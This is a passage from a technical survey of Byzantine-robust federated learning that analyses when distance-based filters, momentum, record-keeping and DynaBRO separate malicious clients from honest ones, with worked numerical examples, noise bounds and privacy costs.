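| Distance to median | γ > 2r_b√(K_b/(K/2 − B)) | Δ > r_a + 4.74r_b | Δ > r_a + 5.90r_b |
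| Linking | γ > 2r_b | Δ > r_a + 3r_b | Δ > r_a + 3r_b |

In an example with ten clients, three of them malicious, and with Δ = 1, r_a = 0.05 and r_b = 0.1, the margin γ is 0.85. The farthest-neighbour condition holds because 6 × 0.85 = 5.1 exceeds 3 × 1.15 + 3 × 0.2 = 4.05. The nearest-neighbour condition (3.4 > 1.2) and the linking condition (0.85 > 0.2) hold by larger ratios.

If r_b doubles to 0.2, γ falls to 0.75. The farthest-neighbour condition now fails, because 4.5 is less than 4.95. The nearest-neighbour condition still holds, at 3.0 against 2.4, and so does the linking condition, at 0.75 against 0.4. (The median condition also holds, but only just, at 0.750 against 0.748.)

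In general, the farthest-neighbour condition implies the nearest-neighbour condition, which in turn implies the linking condition. Adding a fourth attacker widens the differences between their upper limits on r_b. With the same Δ and r_a, r_b must then be below 0.05 for the farthest-neighbour condition, about 0.158 for the nearest-neighbour condition and about 0.317 for the linking condition.

The same argument applies to Krum's original score. An honest client's score is at most (K_b − 2)(2r_b)², and a malicious client's is at least (K_b − B − 1)γ². For these bounds to separate the two groups among ten clients, γ has to exceed about 2.6r_b with three attackers and about 2.2r_b with two. The second threshold is in line with the one Tijani and colleagues give for selecting one client out of ten.

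### What happens when a condition fails

All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because the proofs compare the lowest possible attacker score with the highest possible honest-client score, and these two extremes need not occur together.

To see this for the farthest-neighbour score, place the clients on a line with p at 0, q at 1 and r_b = 0.2. Six honest clients are at 0.2, on the attackers' side of p, and one is at −0.2. One attacker is at 0.95 and two are at 1.05. The highest honest score is 4.85, for the client at −0.2, and the lowest malicious score is 4.90, for the attacker at 0.95, so the ranking is correct even though the condition fails. If the honest clients move out to 0.21 and −0.21, the honest client's score rises to 4.94 and the attacker's falls to 4.86, and the server removes the honest client instead of the attacker. The nearest-neighbour score still ranks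 the two correctly, with 2.52 for the honest client and 3.16 for the attacker.

The difference between the two scores is larger when attackers are scattered. In the farthest-neighbour condition, r_a counts twice because it reduces the smallest possible distance between an attacker and an honest client and increases the largest. With three attackers among ten clients, each unit of r_a requires three more units of Δ, compared with one for nearest neighbours or linking.

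Another example on a line shows this drawback. Four honest clients are at −2 and three are at 2, while the attackers are at 9, 100 and 100. The closest attacker is 7 away from the nearest honest client, and no two honest clients are more than 4 apart.

| Client | Sum over six farthest | Sum over six nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, at −2 | 227 | 12 |
| Honest, at 2 | 215 | 16 |
| Malicious, at 9 | 226 | 54 |
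| Malicious, at 100 | 604 | 487 |

The farthest-neighbour score removes the two attackers at 100 and one of the honest clients at −2, but keeps the attacker at 9. The nearest-neighbour score and linking with a cut-off of 4 both remove all three attackers.

This is much the same trick that defeats the sum of all distances. The remote attackers add about 200 to the score of every honest client, but slightly less to the score of the attacker at 9, because it is closer to them. No two histograms are more than √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, which limits how remote an attacker can be. Dividing all the positions in the example by 100 brings it within that limit without changing the ranking.

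The bound γ > 2r_b for linking cannot be improved in general. Suppose three clients are at −1, four at 0 and three at 1. If the three at 1 are malicious, the honest centre is at −0.5 and r_b = 0.5, while Δ = 1.5 and r_a = 0. That gives γ = 1, exactly 2r_b. If the three at −1 are malicious instead, the honest centre moves to 0.5, but r_b, Δ, r_a and γ are unchanged. The server receives identical vectors in both cases, so no score computed from them can be right in both.

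Bareilles and colleagues use almost the same arrangement to find a limit on how robust Multi-Krum can be. If the attackers move from 1 to 0.99, they are slightly closer to the four clients in the middle than the honest clients at −1 are. In Bareilles and colleagues' version of the score, the average squared distance is 0.560 for the attackers and 0.571 for the honest clients at −1. Multi-Krum with m = 7 therefore keeps all three attackers and discards three honest clients.

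### Combining proximity with dissimilarity

Nearest-neighbour scores favour clients with close companions, and colluding attackers can supply these for one another by sending similar updates. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, treat excessive similarity as a sign of collusion. Their method, ProDiGy, works on parameter updates, and a high score means that the server trusts the client:

1. Sort the client's squared distances to the others. Leave out the B − 1 smallest and the B largest, add up the rest and take one over the sum. This is the proximity score.
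2. Take the client together with its B − 1 nearest neighbours. Divide the standard deviation of these B updates by the length of their mean. This is the dissimilarity score.
3. Multiply the two scores.
4. Set the B lowest products to zero and average the updates, using the products as weights.

If all B attackers send the same update, the standard deviation within the group is zero, so their dissimilarity scores are zero and the server ignores them.

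The proximity score is a good one in its own right. A malicious client has only B − 1 malicious companions, so leaving out its B − 1 smallest distances ensures that every remaining distance is at least γ. An honest client has K_b − 1 honest companions, so once its B largest distances are gone, every remaining distance is at most 2r_b. Both scores cover the same number of distances, K − 2B. The proximity score alone therefore ranks every client correctly if γ > 2r_b, the best possible condition, and unlike linking it does not need a cut-off based on r_b. (This argument is again a derivation from the definition, not a result from the paper.)

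Multiplying by the dissimilarity score loses that guarantee. The score divides by the length of the mean, which attackers can make tiny by choosing updates that nearly cancel out. Suppose seven honest clients send 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, and so on up to 1.15, and three attackers send −0.1, 0 and 0.101. The attackers' mean is 0.0003, so their dissimilarity score is about 246, compared with about 0.04 for honest clients. The products of their two scores are between 58 and 90, while no honest client's product exceeds 0.7. ProDiGy then removes three honest clients and returns an average of about 0.02, although the honest average is 1, so training would almost stop. The proximity score alone would have identified all three attackers, since the margin here is about 0.75 and 2r_b is 0.3.

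Ergisi and colleagues did not test this attack, and they leave theoretical guarantees to future work. They trained an image classifier with ten classes on ten clients, three of them malicious, with very different mixes of classes in their data. They compared ProDiGy with Krum and other rules, which they strengthened by first replacing each update with an average over its nearest neighbours. In one set-up, the attackers sent updates shifted from the honest average by a multiple of the honest standard deviation. Accuracy with Krum fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Accuracy with ProDiGy was 56%, compared with 58% without an attack.

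ProDiGy did worst against attackers who reversed the sign of their updates. When clients smoothed their updates over successive rounds, its accuracy was 39%, while plain averaging with no defence reached 53%. In one round of such an attack, Ergisi and colleagues found a malicious client closer to an honest client than another honest client was. When that happens, γ cannot exceed 2r_b, so none of the conditions above can hold. Averaging did better here because it kept every honest update, while the defences sometimes mistook malicious updates for honest ones.

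### The cost of comparing every pair

All these rules except the distance to the median compare every pair of clients. With K clients there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the time needed to compare each pair is proportional to d, the number of model parameters. Krum's total running time grows as K²(d + log K), where the logarithm comes from sorting the distances, and ProDiGy's grows as K²d. With 100 clients and a million parameters, the server has to compare 4,950 pairs of vectors, or about five billion pairs of numbers, in every round.

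Comparing histograms takes far less computation. With 100 bins, the same 4,950 pairs require about 495,000 comparisons, and the server makes them only once, after training. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients. With 10,000 clients there are about 50 million pairs, so even 100-bin histograms require about five billion comparisons, and a full table of distances has 100 million entries.

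For federations of that size, Lari and colleagues suggest comparing only random pairs, comparing each client with a few reference vectors, or grouping similar clients first. The exact-filtering proof does not automatically carry over to these approximations, because it relies on each client's distances to all the others. If the random sample for an honest client includes most of the attackers, that client's score can be higher than the proof allows. Scoring clients by distance to the median needs no such approximation, since the server computes one median and then only K distances.

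## Sampling noise and the spread of honest clients

The conditions in the last section treat the honest radius r_b as known, but a server has to work it out from information such as the number of examples each client used. For histograms of prediction errors, Lari and colleagues' formula adds a term for training error to a term for sampling noise. To isolate the sampling noise, suppose that every honest client has the ideal model and that all their errors come from the same distribution.

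### Bounding a histogram bin by bin

Let v_h be the fraction of a client's N errors that falls into bin h, out of H bins, and let p_h be the value this fraction would approach with unlimited data. Lari and colleagues bound the distance between the two histograms in three steps:

1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1 strays from its expected value. For one bin, the probability that v_h and p_h differ by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2Nε²).
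2. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. With H bins at each of K_b honest clients, the sum is 2HK_b × exp(−2Nε²). Setting it equal to a chosen failure probability δ gives ε = √(log(2HK_b/δ)/(2N)).
3. If each of the H entries is off by at most ε, the whole histogram is off by at most √H × ε.

The sampling part of the honest radius is therefore

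r_b = √(H/2) × √(log(2HK_b/δ)/N),

with a natural logarithm.

In Lari and colleagues' experiments on superconductor data, 80 honest clients each had 1,000 held-out examples, and the histograms usually had 100 bins. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives r_b ≈ 0.80, which is too large to be useful. Even if r_a = 0, linking, which had the weakest condition in the last section, requires a centre distance above 3r_b ≈ 2.4, but two histograms can be at most 1.41 apart.

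The first and third steps give looser bounds than necessary. If the errors spread evenly over the bins, each bin should receive about ten of a client's 1,000 errors, give or take three. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how rarely an error lands in any given bin, so it allows a deviation of 80. The third step then allows all 100 bins to be off by 80 at once. Those deviations would add up to 8,000, but the deviations of a histogram of 1,000 errors cannot add up to more than 2,000.

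### Bounding the whole histogram at once

We derived the tighter bound below, which does not come from Lari and colleagues, by treating the distance between v and p as a single quantity.

The expected squared distance is the sum of the variances of the bins, each of which is p_h(1 − p_h)/N. Since the p_h add up to 1, this sum is less than 1/N, so the expected distance is less than 1/√N however many bins there are.

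McDiarmid's inequality limits how far the distance can rise above its expected value. It covers any quantity computed from N independent examples. If replacing one example never changes the quantity by more than c, the probability that it exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/(Nc²)). Replacing one error takes 1/N from one bin and adds it to another, which moves the histogram by √2/N. With c = √2/N, the probability is at most exp(−Nt²) for one client and K_b × exp(−Nt²) for all of them. Setting the latter equal to δ and solving for t gives

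r_b = 1/√N + √(log(K_b/δ)/N).

With the same numbers as before, r_b ≈ 0.032 + 0.086 ≈ 0.12. The bin-by-bin formula would need about 46,000 examples per client to give a value this low. As a check, *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) applies an inequality to gradients that also works for histograms, where it gives 0.18, again with no dependence on H. Even 0.12 is cautious, because if the errors spread evenly over the bins, the farthest of the 80 honest histograms would typically be only about 0.04 from p.

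Both formulas assume that the server sets the bins without using the examples that the clients then sort into them. If the server set the top of the range from those examples' errors, replacing the largest error could move every bin edge and change the whole histogram. Lari and colleagues note that using separate examples for the trial run avoids this.

The two formulas also lead to different choices for the number of bins. Lari and colleagues varied H while 20 of 100 clients attacked by adding noise to their errors. The table compares the radii with the average number of attackers that the filter missed across four versions of the training method.

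| Bins | r_b, bin by bin | r_b, whole histogram | Attackers missed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Detection improved as the number of bins grew, although the bin-by-bin radius would favour using few. Finer bins can reveal differences that coarse ones hide, and they add little to the scatter among honest clients. The improvement has a limit, because once each of a client's 1,000 errors has its own bin, any two histograms with no occupied bin in common are 0.045 apart, whether the clients are honest or not.

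### How gradients scatter

During training, the server compares updates instead of histograms. Much of the theory covers the simplest case, in which each client sends one gradient per round. A gradient lists how steeply the error changes with each parameter, averaged over a batch of examples.

Let σ² be the expected squared distance between the gradient for one random example and the average gradient over the whole distribution. For a batch of b independent examples, the expected squared distance falls to σ²/b, so a typical honest gradient is about σ/√b from that average. If each of the gradient's d entries has standard deviation s for a single example, this distance is s√(d/b), so it doubles when the model has four times as many parameters.

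Adding bins to a histogram does not have this effect, because each error adds a single count and more bins only divide up the same counts. A gradient, by contrast, has a separate noisy entry for every parameter.

The distance σ/√b is only typical, and guaranteeing a radius requires a further assumption. Alistarh and colleagues assume that the noise vector in a single gradient has length at most M. The sum of T independent noise vectors then has length at most M√(2T log(2/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Although d does not appear in this bound, the dimension still matters because M usually grows with the number of parameters.

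The shape of the scatter among honest gradients can also mislead a distance test. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) trained a model to recognize digits with 16 honest clients and no attackers. Each class had half as many images as the one before, and each client computed its gradient from a single image. Gradients for images of the same class are close together, so clients that drew a rare class looked like outliers. Models trained with Krum or the coordinate-wise median reached at most 75% accuracy, the share of images in the two most common classes, because they learned those two and ignored the other eight. Larger batches reduce the problem because each one mixes several classes.

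Malicious clients can avoid detection by keeping their updates within the spread of honest ones. In *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) put the bias such clients can add in each round without standing out at around σ√(B/K). Larger batches reduce this bias, but over T rounds each batch would need on the order of T examples, according to the paper. Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds would require 100 million gradient computations per client, compared with 10,000 if each client used one example per round.

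### Variance reduction

Clients can reduce the noise with less computation by correcting each new gradient with ones they have already computed. *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* (Wu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) does this with an existing method, SAGA. Each client keeps a table of the latest gradient for each of its examples. In each round it picks one example at random, computes its new gradient, subtracts the old one in the table and adds the average of the table.

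Suppose a client has four examples and the model has one parameter. The current gradients are 1, 3, 5 and 7, with an average of 4, so sending one at random gives a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the table holds slightly outdated values of 1.2, 3.1, 5.3 and 7.2, with an average of 4.2, the four possible corrected gradients are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0. Their average is still 4, but their standard deviation is about 0.07.

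Wu and colleagues combine the corrected gradients by taking the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. They prove that its expected squared error is at most

C² × (inner variation + outer variation), with C = (2 − 2B/K)/(1 − 2B/K).

The inner variation is the average noise variance at each honest client, and the outer variation measures how much the clients' expected gradients differ. The factor C² is about 7 when 20% of clients are malicious and 36 when 40% are, so noise is more harmful when more clients are malicious.

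SAGA reduces only the inner variation. The corrected gradient approaches the average over the client's own examples, but two clients with 600 images each from the same source still have different averages. That part of the sampling noise shrinks only if the clients collect more data. SAGA also needs memory for its table of past gradients, one per example. With 1,000 examples and a million parameters, storing every gradient in full would take a billion numbers.

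### Momentum

Honest noise changes from round to round, but an attacker who wants to move the model in a particular direction has to keep pushing the same way. Suppose honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1 in some coordinate, and a malicious client adds 0.5 in every round. This shift is hard to distinguish from noise in any single round. If the server averages each client's gradients over 100 rounds at a fixed model, the standard deviation of the honest noise falls to 0.1 while the shift remains 0.5, which puts the malicious client's average five standard deviations from the honest centre.

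A server that uses only the current round's updates cannot exploit this. Karimireddy and colleagues study all rules whose result would not change if someone shuffled the clients' identities separately in each round. These include Krum, the coordinate-wise median and other rules without memory. For any such rule, there is a training problem on which the error stays above roughly (B/K)σ²/μ however many rounds are run, where μ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum. The proof requires at least 4(1 + log T) attackers for T rounds, or about 32 for 1,000 rounds, so it does not cover small federations.

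The remedy they propose is momentum. Instead of its latest gradient, each honest client sends a running average:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × new gradient.

This gives most of the weight to roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. If the noise is independent between rounds, its standard deviation eventually shrinks to √((1 − β)/(1 + β)) times its original value (0.23 for β = 0.9 and 0.07 for β = 0.99). A constant shift stays the same size, so relative to the noise in the example above, it grows from half a standard deviation to about two for β = 0.9 or seven for β = 0.99.

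In the earlier million-parameter example, the honest radius was about 1 and the shift was 0.1. With β = 0.99, both radii fall to 0.07, and the margin γ is still slightly negative. With β = 0.999, they fall to about 0.022 and γ rises to 0.055. That is just over 2r_b, so linking would separate the groups if the attackers kept the same shift. They could use a smaller shift, but it would do less damage.

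Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum works with any aggregation rule whose error is proportional to the honest variance and the share of attackers. The average squared length of the gradient, which is zero when training has settled, then falls roughly in proportion to σ√((1/K + B/K)/T). Because it approaches zero over time, momentum overcomes the limit on rules without memory. In image recognition experiments with 25 clients, momentum generally improved all the rules they tested, especially against attacks that repeat small shifts.

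The theorem assumes that every client takes part in every round and that all clients' data come from the same distribution. If the server instead picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, a memory of 100 gradients per client covers about 1,000 rounds, and the older gradients may have been computed on a very different model.

### Removing clients on their record

Momentum reduces the honest scatter but leaves it to the aggregation rule to deal with the attackers. Alistarh and colleagues instead have the server keep a record of each client and remove those whose records are suspicious. In each round, their algorithm, ByzantineSGD, does the following:

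1. It adds each client's gradient to a running sum for that client.
2. It also multiplies each entry of the gradient by how far that parameter has moved since training began, adds up the products, and adds the result to a second running total.
3. It picks a reference client whose running sum is close to those of more than half of the clients. For the second total, the reference is the median.
4. It permanently removes any client whose sum or total is too far from the reference, or whose latest gradient is more than 4M from a similar reference for that round.
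5. It updates the model with the gradients of the remaining clients.

The cut-off for the running sums is 4M√(T log(16KT/δ)). For the second total, the server multiplies this by D, the farthest the model may move from its starting point. The cut-offs and accumulated honest noise both grow with the square root of the number of rounds, whereas the sum of a constant shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

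The running sum alone would miss an attacker who pushes one way when that does harm and the opposite way when it does not. The harm a client can do depends on its errors multiplied by the distance from the model to the best solution. That distance can be split into the part from the best solution to the starting point and the part from the starting point to the current model. The first part never changes, so limiting the running sum is enough to limit the harm from it. The second total limits the rest.

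With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never removes an honest client. It may keep some attackers, but they can do only limited damage. With 100 clients, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, a surviving attacker's average deviation is provably at most 0.44M per round. With a million rounds, this limit falls to 0.05M. In a single round, the same attacker could deviate by up to 7M.

These guarantees rest on the strong assumptions that the noise has a strict limit and that all clients' data come from the same distribution. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the first assumption rules out even normally distributed noise, which has no maximum. The second fails when an honest client has unusual data. Such a client deviates in the same direction round after round, so its deviation accumulates just as an attacker's does, and the server may remove it permanently.

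The proof also requires a convex objective, whose error surface is shaped like a single bowl, and the training objectives of neural networks are not convex. Allen-Zhu, Ebrahimian, Li and Alistarh extended the method to non-convex problems in 2021 with SafeguardSGD. Dorfman and colleagues describe it as keeping records over windows of about T^(5/8) rounds, or roughly 300 rounds when T is 10,000, ignoring constants. It can either remove suspects permanently or clear the list at the end of each window. Karimireddy and colleagues consider permanent removal very risky and say that clearing the list makes the result sensitive to the choice of settings.

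### Attackers that change identity

Using any of these records means assuming that a client that is malicious now was also malicious in earlier rounds. Suppose the clients take turns, with a different fifth adding the shift of 0.5 in each round. Every client's average shift is then 0.1, so the server can't tell their records apart, even though the attack moves the average gradient by 0.1 in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues note that their limit on rules without memory applies to every algorithm if the malicious clients can change each round. They suggest registering participants in advance, which stops one attacker from posing as many clients but not from taking over registered clients in turn.

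Clients can also switch between malicious and honest without any plan, for instance when a software update introduces or fixes a security flaw. Momentum makes these switches more harmful because a client that becomes honest again keeps sending an average that includes its earlier false gradients. Dorfman and colleagues constructed an attack that biases all the clients' averages at once while changing which clients are malicious in only about √T rounds.

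Their remedy, DynaBRO, gets the benefit of averaging within a single round. The server tosses a coin until it gets heads and calls the number of tosses J. Each client computes 2^J gradients from separate examples, all at the current model. The server takes each client's first gradient, its average over the first half of the gradients and its average over all of them. It combines the clients' vectors with a robust rule in each case, which gives g₀, g_(J−1) and g_J. It then updates the model with

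g₀ + 2^J × (g_J − g_(J−1)).

Since J has the value j with probability 1/2^j, the factor 2^J makes each difference count once on average. With 1,024 rounds, the server uses values of J up to ten and falls back on g₀ if J is larger. The differences then add up to g₁₀ − g₀, and adding g₀ leaves g₁₀. So the expected update is the same as if every client had computed 1,024 gradients, although each client computes only about ten per round on average. However, individual updates are noisier than they would be with all 1,024 gradients.

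Changes in which clients are malicious no longer matter if they happen between rounds, but a client can still turn malicious partway through a round. The factor 2^J could then magnify a false difference, so the server also uses g₀ alone if g_J and g_(J−1) are farther apart than honest noise would explain. Dorfman and colleagues prove that training converges almost as fast as with fixed attackers if the set of malicious clients changes partway through at most about √T of the rounds. With more such rounds, the error grows in proportion to their number. The proof assumes that all clients draw from the same distribution, and the method limits the harm from malicious clients without identifying them.

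One experiment compared DynaBRO, without its check on the differences, with momentum on digit recognition with 17 clients, eight of them malicious at any time. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the malicious group changed every 100 rounds, which is about the length of momentum's memory at that setting. With β = 0.9, momentum still worked when the group changed every 20 rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy remained stable when the group changed every five rounds. On a harder image task with relatively few malicious clients in each round, momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO.

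### Noise added for privacy

Some clients add noise to their updates to limit what the updates reveal. Under differential privacy, they add enough that the presence of any one record, or any one client, hardly changes the probability of any result.

In the standard method for protecting individual records, as described in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each client limits each example's gradient to a maximum length C, sums the gradients in the batch, adds random noise with standard deviation σ_m × C to each entry, and divides by the batch size b. The added noise then has a length of about σ_m × C × √d / b. With d = one million parameters, a batch of 100 and σ_m = C = 1, that length is about 10, whereas the sampling noise is typically no more than 0.1 and the average gradient is at most 1. The honest radius therefore grows about a hundredfold, and Li and colleagues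 found that such noise can hide malicious updates from existing filters.

Lari and colleagues point out that sending histogram counts instead of individual errors gives no formal privacy guarantee, and that adding noise to the counts would weaken robustness or accuracy. Suppose each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each of its 100 bin counts. With 1,000 examples, this moves the histogram by about 10 × √100/1,000 = 0.1, almost as much as the sampling radius of 0.12. With 200 bins, the noise moves it by about 0.14. Privacy noise is therefore a reason for the server to use fewer bins, even though more bins improved detection without noise.

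If the clients trust the server, it can add the noise after combining their updates, which leaves the distances between clients unchanged. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, study this arrangement for a guarantee that protects each client's entire dataset. They prove that no algorithm can avoid a certain error on every training problem. Up to a constant factor, the expected squared length of the final gradient is at least

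(B/K) × G² + (1 + B/K) × P × d × G²/K_b²,

where G measures the differences between honest clients' data, and P grows as the privacy guarantee gets stricter. The first term is the cost of having attackers and the second is the cost of privacy. To keep the second term constant, a model with 100 times as many parameters needs ten times as many honest clients.

With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the second term is about 1.9 times as large as with none, both because of the factor 1 + B/K and because there are fewer honest clients. But the formula leaves out a constant factor, so we can't infer an effect of that size from it. Its dependence on the number of parameters is more informative.

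Robust rules can also require the server to add more noise than a plain average would, because changing one client's update may change the result more. Xiang and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by mixing each client's vector with the result the server published in the previous round. If the old result has weight β in the mixture, every distance between clients is multiplied by 1 − β. The ranking by distance stays the same, but each client has less influence on the result, so the server can add less noise.

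## Training error, differing data and the shift of honest clients

The sampling formulas left out training error and data heterogeneity. Each client's copy of the model is somewhat wrong, which shifts its histogram of prediction errors. The clients' data also differ, so their histograms would differ even with an ideal model. Both effects increase the honest radius r_b, and neither shrinks when clients use more held-out examples.

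### From a parameter error to a histogram shift

Lari and colleagues analyse a linear model, which predicts y from a vector of inputs x by computing wᵀx, the sum of the inputs weighted by the parameters w. Let w* be the ideal parameters and w* + e the parameters of one client's copy, so that e is the client's parameter error. The derivation has four steps:

1. Using w* + e instead of w* changes a prediction by eᵀx, which is at most ‖x‖‖e‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The size of the prediction error, |y − wᵀx|, therefore changes by at most ‖x‖‖e‖ too.
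2. Assume that, for any given inputs, the density of the ideal model's error sizes is at most f_max. An interval of length t then contains at most a fraction f_max × t of the errors. Lari and colleagues conclude that the fraction below any threshold changes by at most 2f_max‖x‖‖e‖.
3. Averaged over the client's inputs, this change is at most 2f_max·L_x·‖e‖, where L_x is the root-mean-square length of x.
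4. The fraction in a bin is the difference between the fractions below its two edges, so it changes by at most twice that amount. With H bins, the whole histogram moves by at most √H times the largest change in any bin.

The histogram therefore shifts by at most

4√H · f_max · L_x · ‖e‖.

Lari and colleagues get r_b by adding this to the sampling term, using the largest L_x and the largest ‖e‖ among the honest clients. One badly trained honest client can therefore make the radius large for all of them. The argument holds for any training method that limits ‖e‖.

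The bound is very loose. A client in the middle of the range that Lari and colleagues simulated has 50 inputs of variance 0.7, normally distributed noise of variance 0.015 and a histogram of 100 bins, which gives f_max ≈ 6.5 and L_x ≈ 5.9. If w* has length 1, a parameter error of 0.03 raises the standard deviation of the prediction errors from 0.122 to 0.125. This hardly changes the histogram, but the bound allows a shift of 46, when the largest possible shift is 1.41.

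A tighter bound, which does not come from the paper, uses the change in the predictions directly. Suppose that for any given inputs the ideal model's signed error, y − w*ᵀx, has a density with a single peak of height g. Moving this distribution sideways by c transfers at most a fraction g × c of it from some places to others, however finely the server divides it into bins. Moving a fraction a of the errors between bins changes the histogram by at most √2 × a, so the shift is at most

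√2 · g · (average absolute difference between the client's and the ideal model's predictions).

For the same client, g ≈ 3.3 and the predictions differ by 0.02 on average, so the bound is about 0.09. The bound does not grow with the number of bins, and it also applies to neural networks, where the distance between parameters can be misleading because different parameters can produce the same predictions.

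### When honest clients have different errors

The formula for r_b also requires all honest clients to have the same distribution of error sizes under the ideal model, though their inputs can differ. A hospital with older patients could meet this condition if the ideal model's errors were as widely spread there as elsewhere, but not if its patients' stays were harder to predict. The linear model adds the assumption that the same w* is right for every client.

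Lari and colleagues acknowledge that client-dependent noise can break the assumption, and it does so in their own synthetic experiments, where the noise variance ranged from 0.005 to 0.025 across clients. Even with the ideal model, 90% of a client's errors would be below 0.12 at the lowest variance and below 0.26 at the highest. The theorem therefore does not cover these experiments, which test whether the filter works without the assumption.

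The triangle inequality gives a way to extend the formula. (This extension is not in the paper.) Let v_k be client k's histogram, p_k the one it would submit with unlimited data, and p_k* the one it would submit with unlimited data and the ideal model. For any reference point p,

‖v_k − p‖ ≤ ‖v_k − p_k‖ + ‖p_k − p_k*‖ + ‖p_k* − p‖.

The first distance is the sampling noise and the second is the shift due to training error. Both earlier bounds still hold, because each compares a client only with itself. The third distance is due to heterogeneity. If r_h is the largest such distance for any honest client, then

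r_b = sampling term + training term + r_h.

Suppose 40 of the 80 honest hospitals have the ideal histogram (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the other 40 have (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If p is the midpoint, (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), then r_h ≈ 0.122. The table is calculated from the whole-histogram sampling formula with δ = 0.05 and no training error. The last column shows 3r_b, the centre distance that linking would need if all attackers sent the same histogram.

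| Held-out examples per client | Sampling term | r_h | r_b | Δ needed for linking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.122 | 0.240 | 0.72 |
| 4,000 | 0.059 | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.54 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.37 |

If attackers report (0.9, 0.1, 0), they are about 0.37 from p, right at the limit that applies with unlimited data. They are exactly as far from the second group of hospitals as the first group is. With more data, the server would only see more clearly that there are three evenly spaced groups.

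### How Rob-FCP measures heterogeneity

In their analysis of Rob-FCP, Kang and colleagues already allow for heterogeneity through σ, the largest difference between two honest clients' underlying histograms. They measure this difference by summing the absolute differences over all bins. For the two kinds of hospital above, σ = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. If each honest histogram is within r of its own underlying histogram, two honest histograms are at most 2r + σ apart.

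Training error has no separate term because σ describes the histograms that clients get with the model they actually have. If that model predicts well for some clients and badly for others, σ is larger. Differences in the data can also make the model worse. In tests without attackers on images from 200 classes, the prediction sets contained 22 classes on average when clients had similar data and 42 when each client had its own mix of classes. Kang and colleagues attribute the increase to a less accurate model.

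In their guarantee for how often the prediction set contains the true answer, heterogeneity costs up to

N_m × σ / (n_b × (1 − τ)),

where N_m is the malicious clients' total number of examples, n_b is the smallest number at any honest client, and τ = B/K_b. Kang and colleagues say that a larger n_b reduces this penalty. That is true if the malicious clients' sample sizes stay the same. If every client collects ten times as many examples, N_m and n_b both grow tenfold and the penalty does not change.

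With 20 malicious clients among 100 and equal sample sizes, the penalty is about 27σ, so σ would have to be below 0.0004 to keep the penalty under one percentage point. Much of the penalty comes from a loose step in the proof, which divides the number of examples the attackers hold by the number the smallest honest client holds, instead of by the total for all clients that pass the filter.

The experimental results are much better than the guarantee. Kang and colleagues made 40% of the clients malicious and varied how much the clients' mixes of classes differed. With a target of 90%, Rob-FCP's prediction sets contained the true class between 88.7% and 91.3% of the time on four image datasets, compared with 78% to 85% without the filter. These rates did not clearly fall as the mixes became more different. But they measure only how often the sets were right, and a filter that removed a few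 honest clients could produce similar rates.

### How local training drives updates apart

Heterogeneity affects raw updates more directly, because each client takes several training steps towards the parameters that best fit its own data. Suppose the model has one parameter w, and two honest clients with equal amounts of data have training errors (w − 1)²/2 and (w + 1)²/2. The shared model starts at w = 0, which minimises their average error. With a step size of 0.1, the clients are at 0.1 and −0.1 after one step, at about 0.65 and −0.65 after ten, and almost at 1 and −1 after 50. Their updates are then about 2 apart, although both clients are honest and the shared model needed no change.

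Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, study this drift when some clients are malicious. They measure heterogeneity by κ, a bound on how far any client's full gradient lies from the average gradient at any parameter values. In the example, κ = 1. They argue that some such bound is necessary because the server does not know which clients are malicious and needs some relation between the honest clients' datasets to filter updates.

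An honest radius follows from κ if each client uses all its data at every step. (This calculation is not in their paper.) Take as the reference point the result of E steps of gradient descent on the clients' average error, from the same start. At each step, a client's gradient differs from the average one by up to κ, which adds up to ηκ to its distance from the reference, where η is the step size. The distance already built up also makes the client compute its gradient at a different point. If gradients change by at most L per unit of distance, this multiplies the existing gap by at most 1 + ηL. After E steps, the client is therefore within

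r_b = κ × ((1 + ηL)^E − 1)/L

of the reference. When ηLE is small, this is approximately ηEκ, so twice as many local steps allow about twice the drift. For the two clients above, ten steps give a bound of 1.59, compared with an actual distance of 0.65.

Data and Diggavi point out that random batches also make clients drift apart, even when their data are identical, because clients draw different examples at each step. When the number of steps E is small, this random drift grows roughly with √E because independent errors partly cancel, while the drift due to heterogeneity grows with E.

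Data and Diggavi also show how κ depends on the amount of data. Suppose each client has n examples and the model has d parameters. Under standard assumptions about how gradients vary,

κ ≤ κ_mean + a term proportional to √(d log(nd)/n),

where κ_mean measures how far the clients' expected gradients are from the average. As with histograms, more data shrink the sampling part and leave the part due to different sources.

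Their server uses a filter from high-dimensional robust statistics, and they prove that training approaches a good model up to an error proportional to

E × [(σ²/b) × (1 + d/K) × (ε + ε′)/ε′ + κ²].

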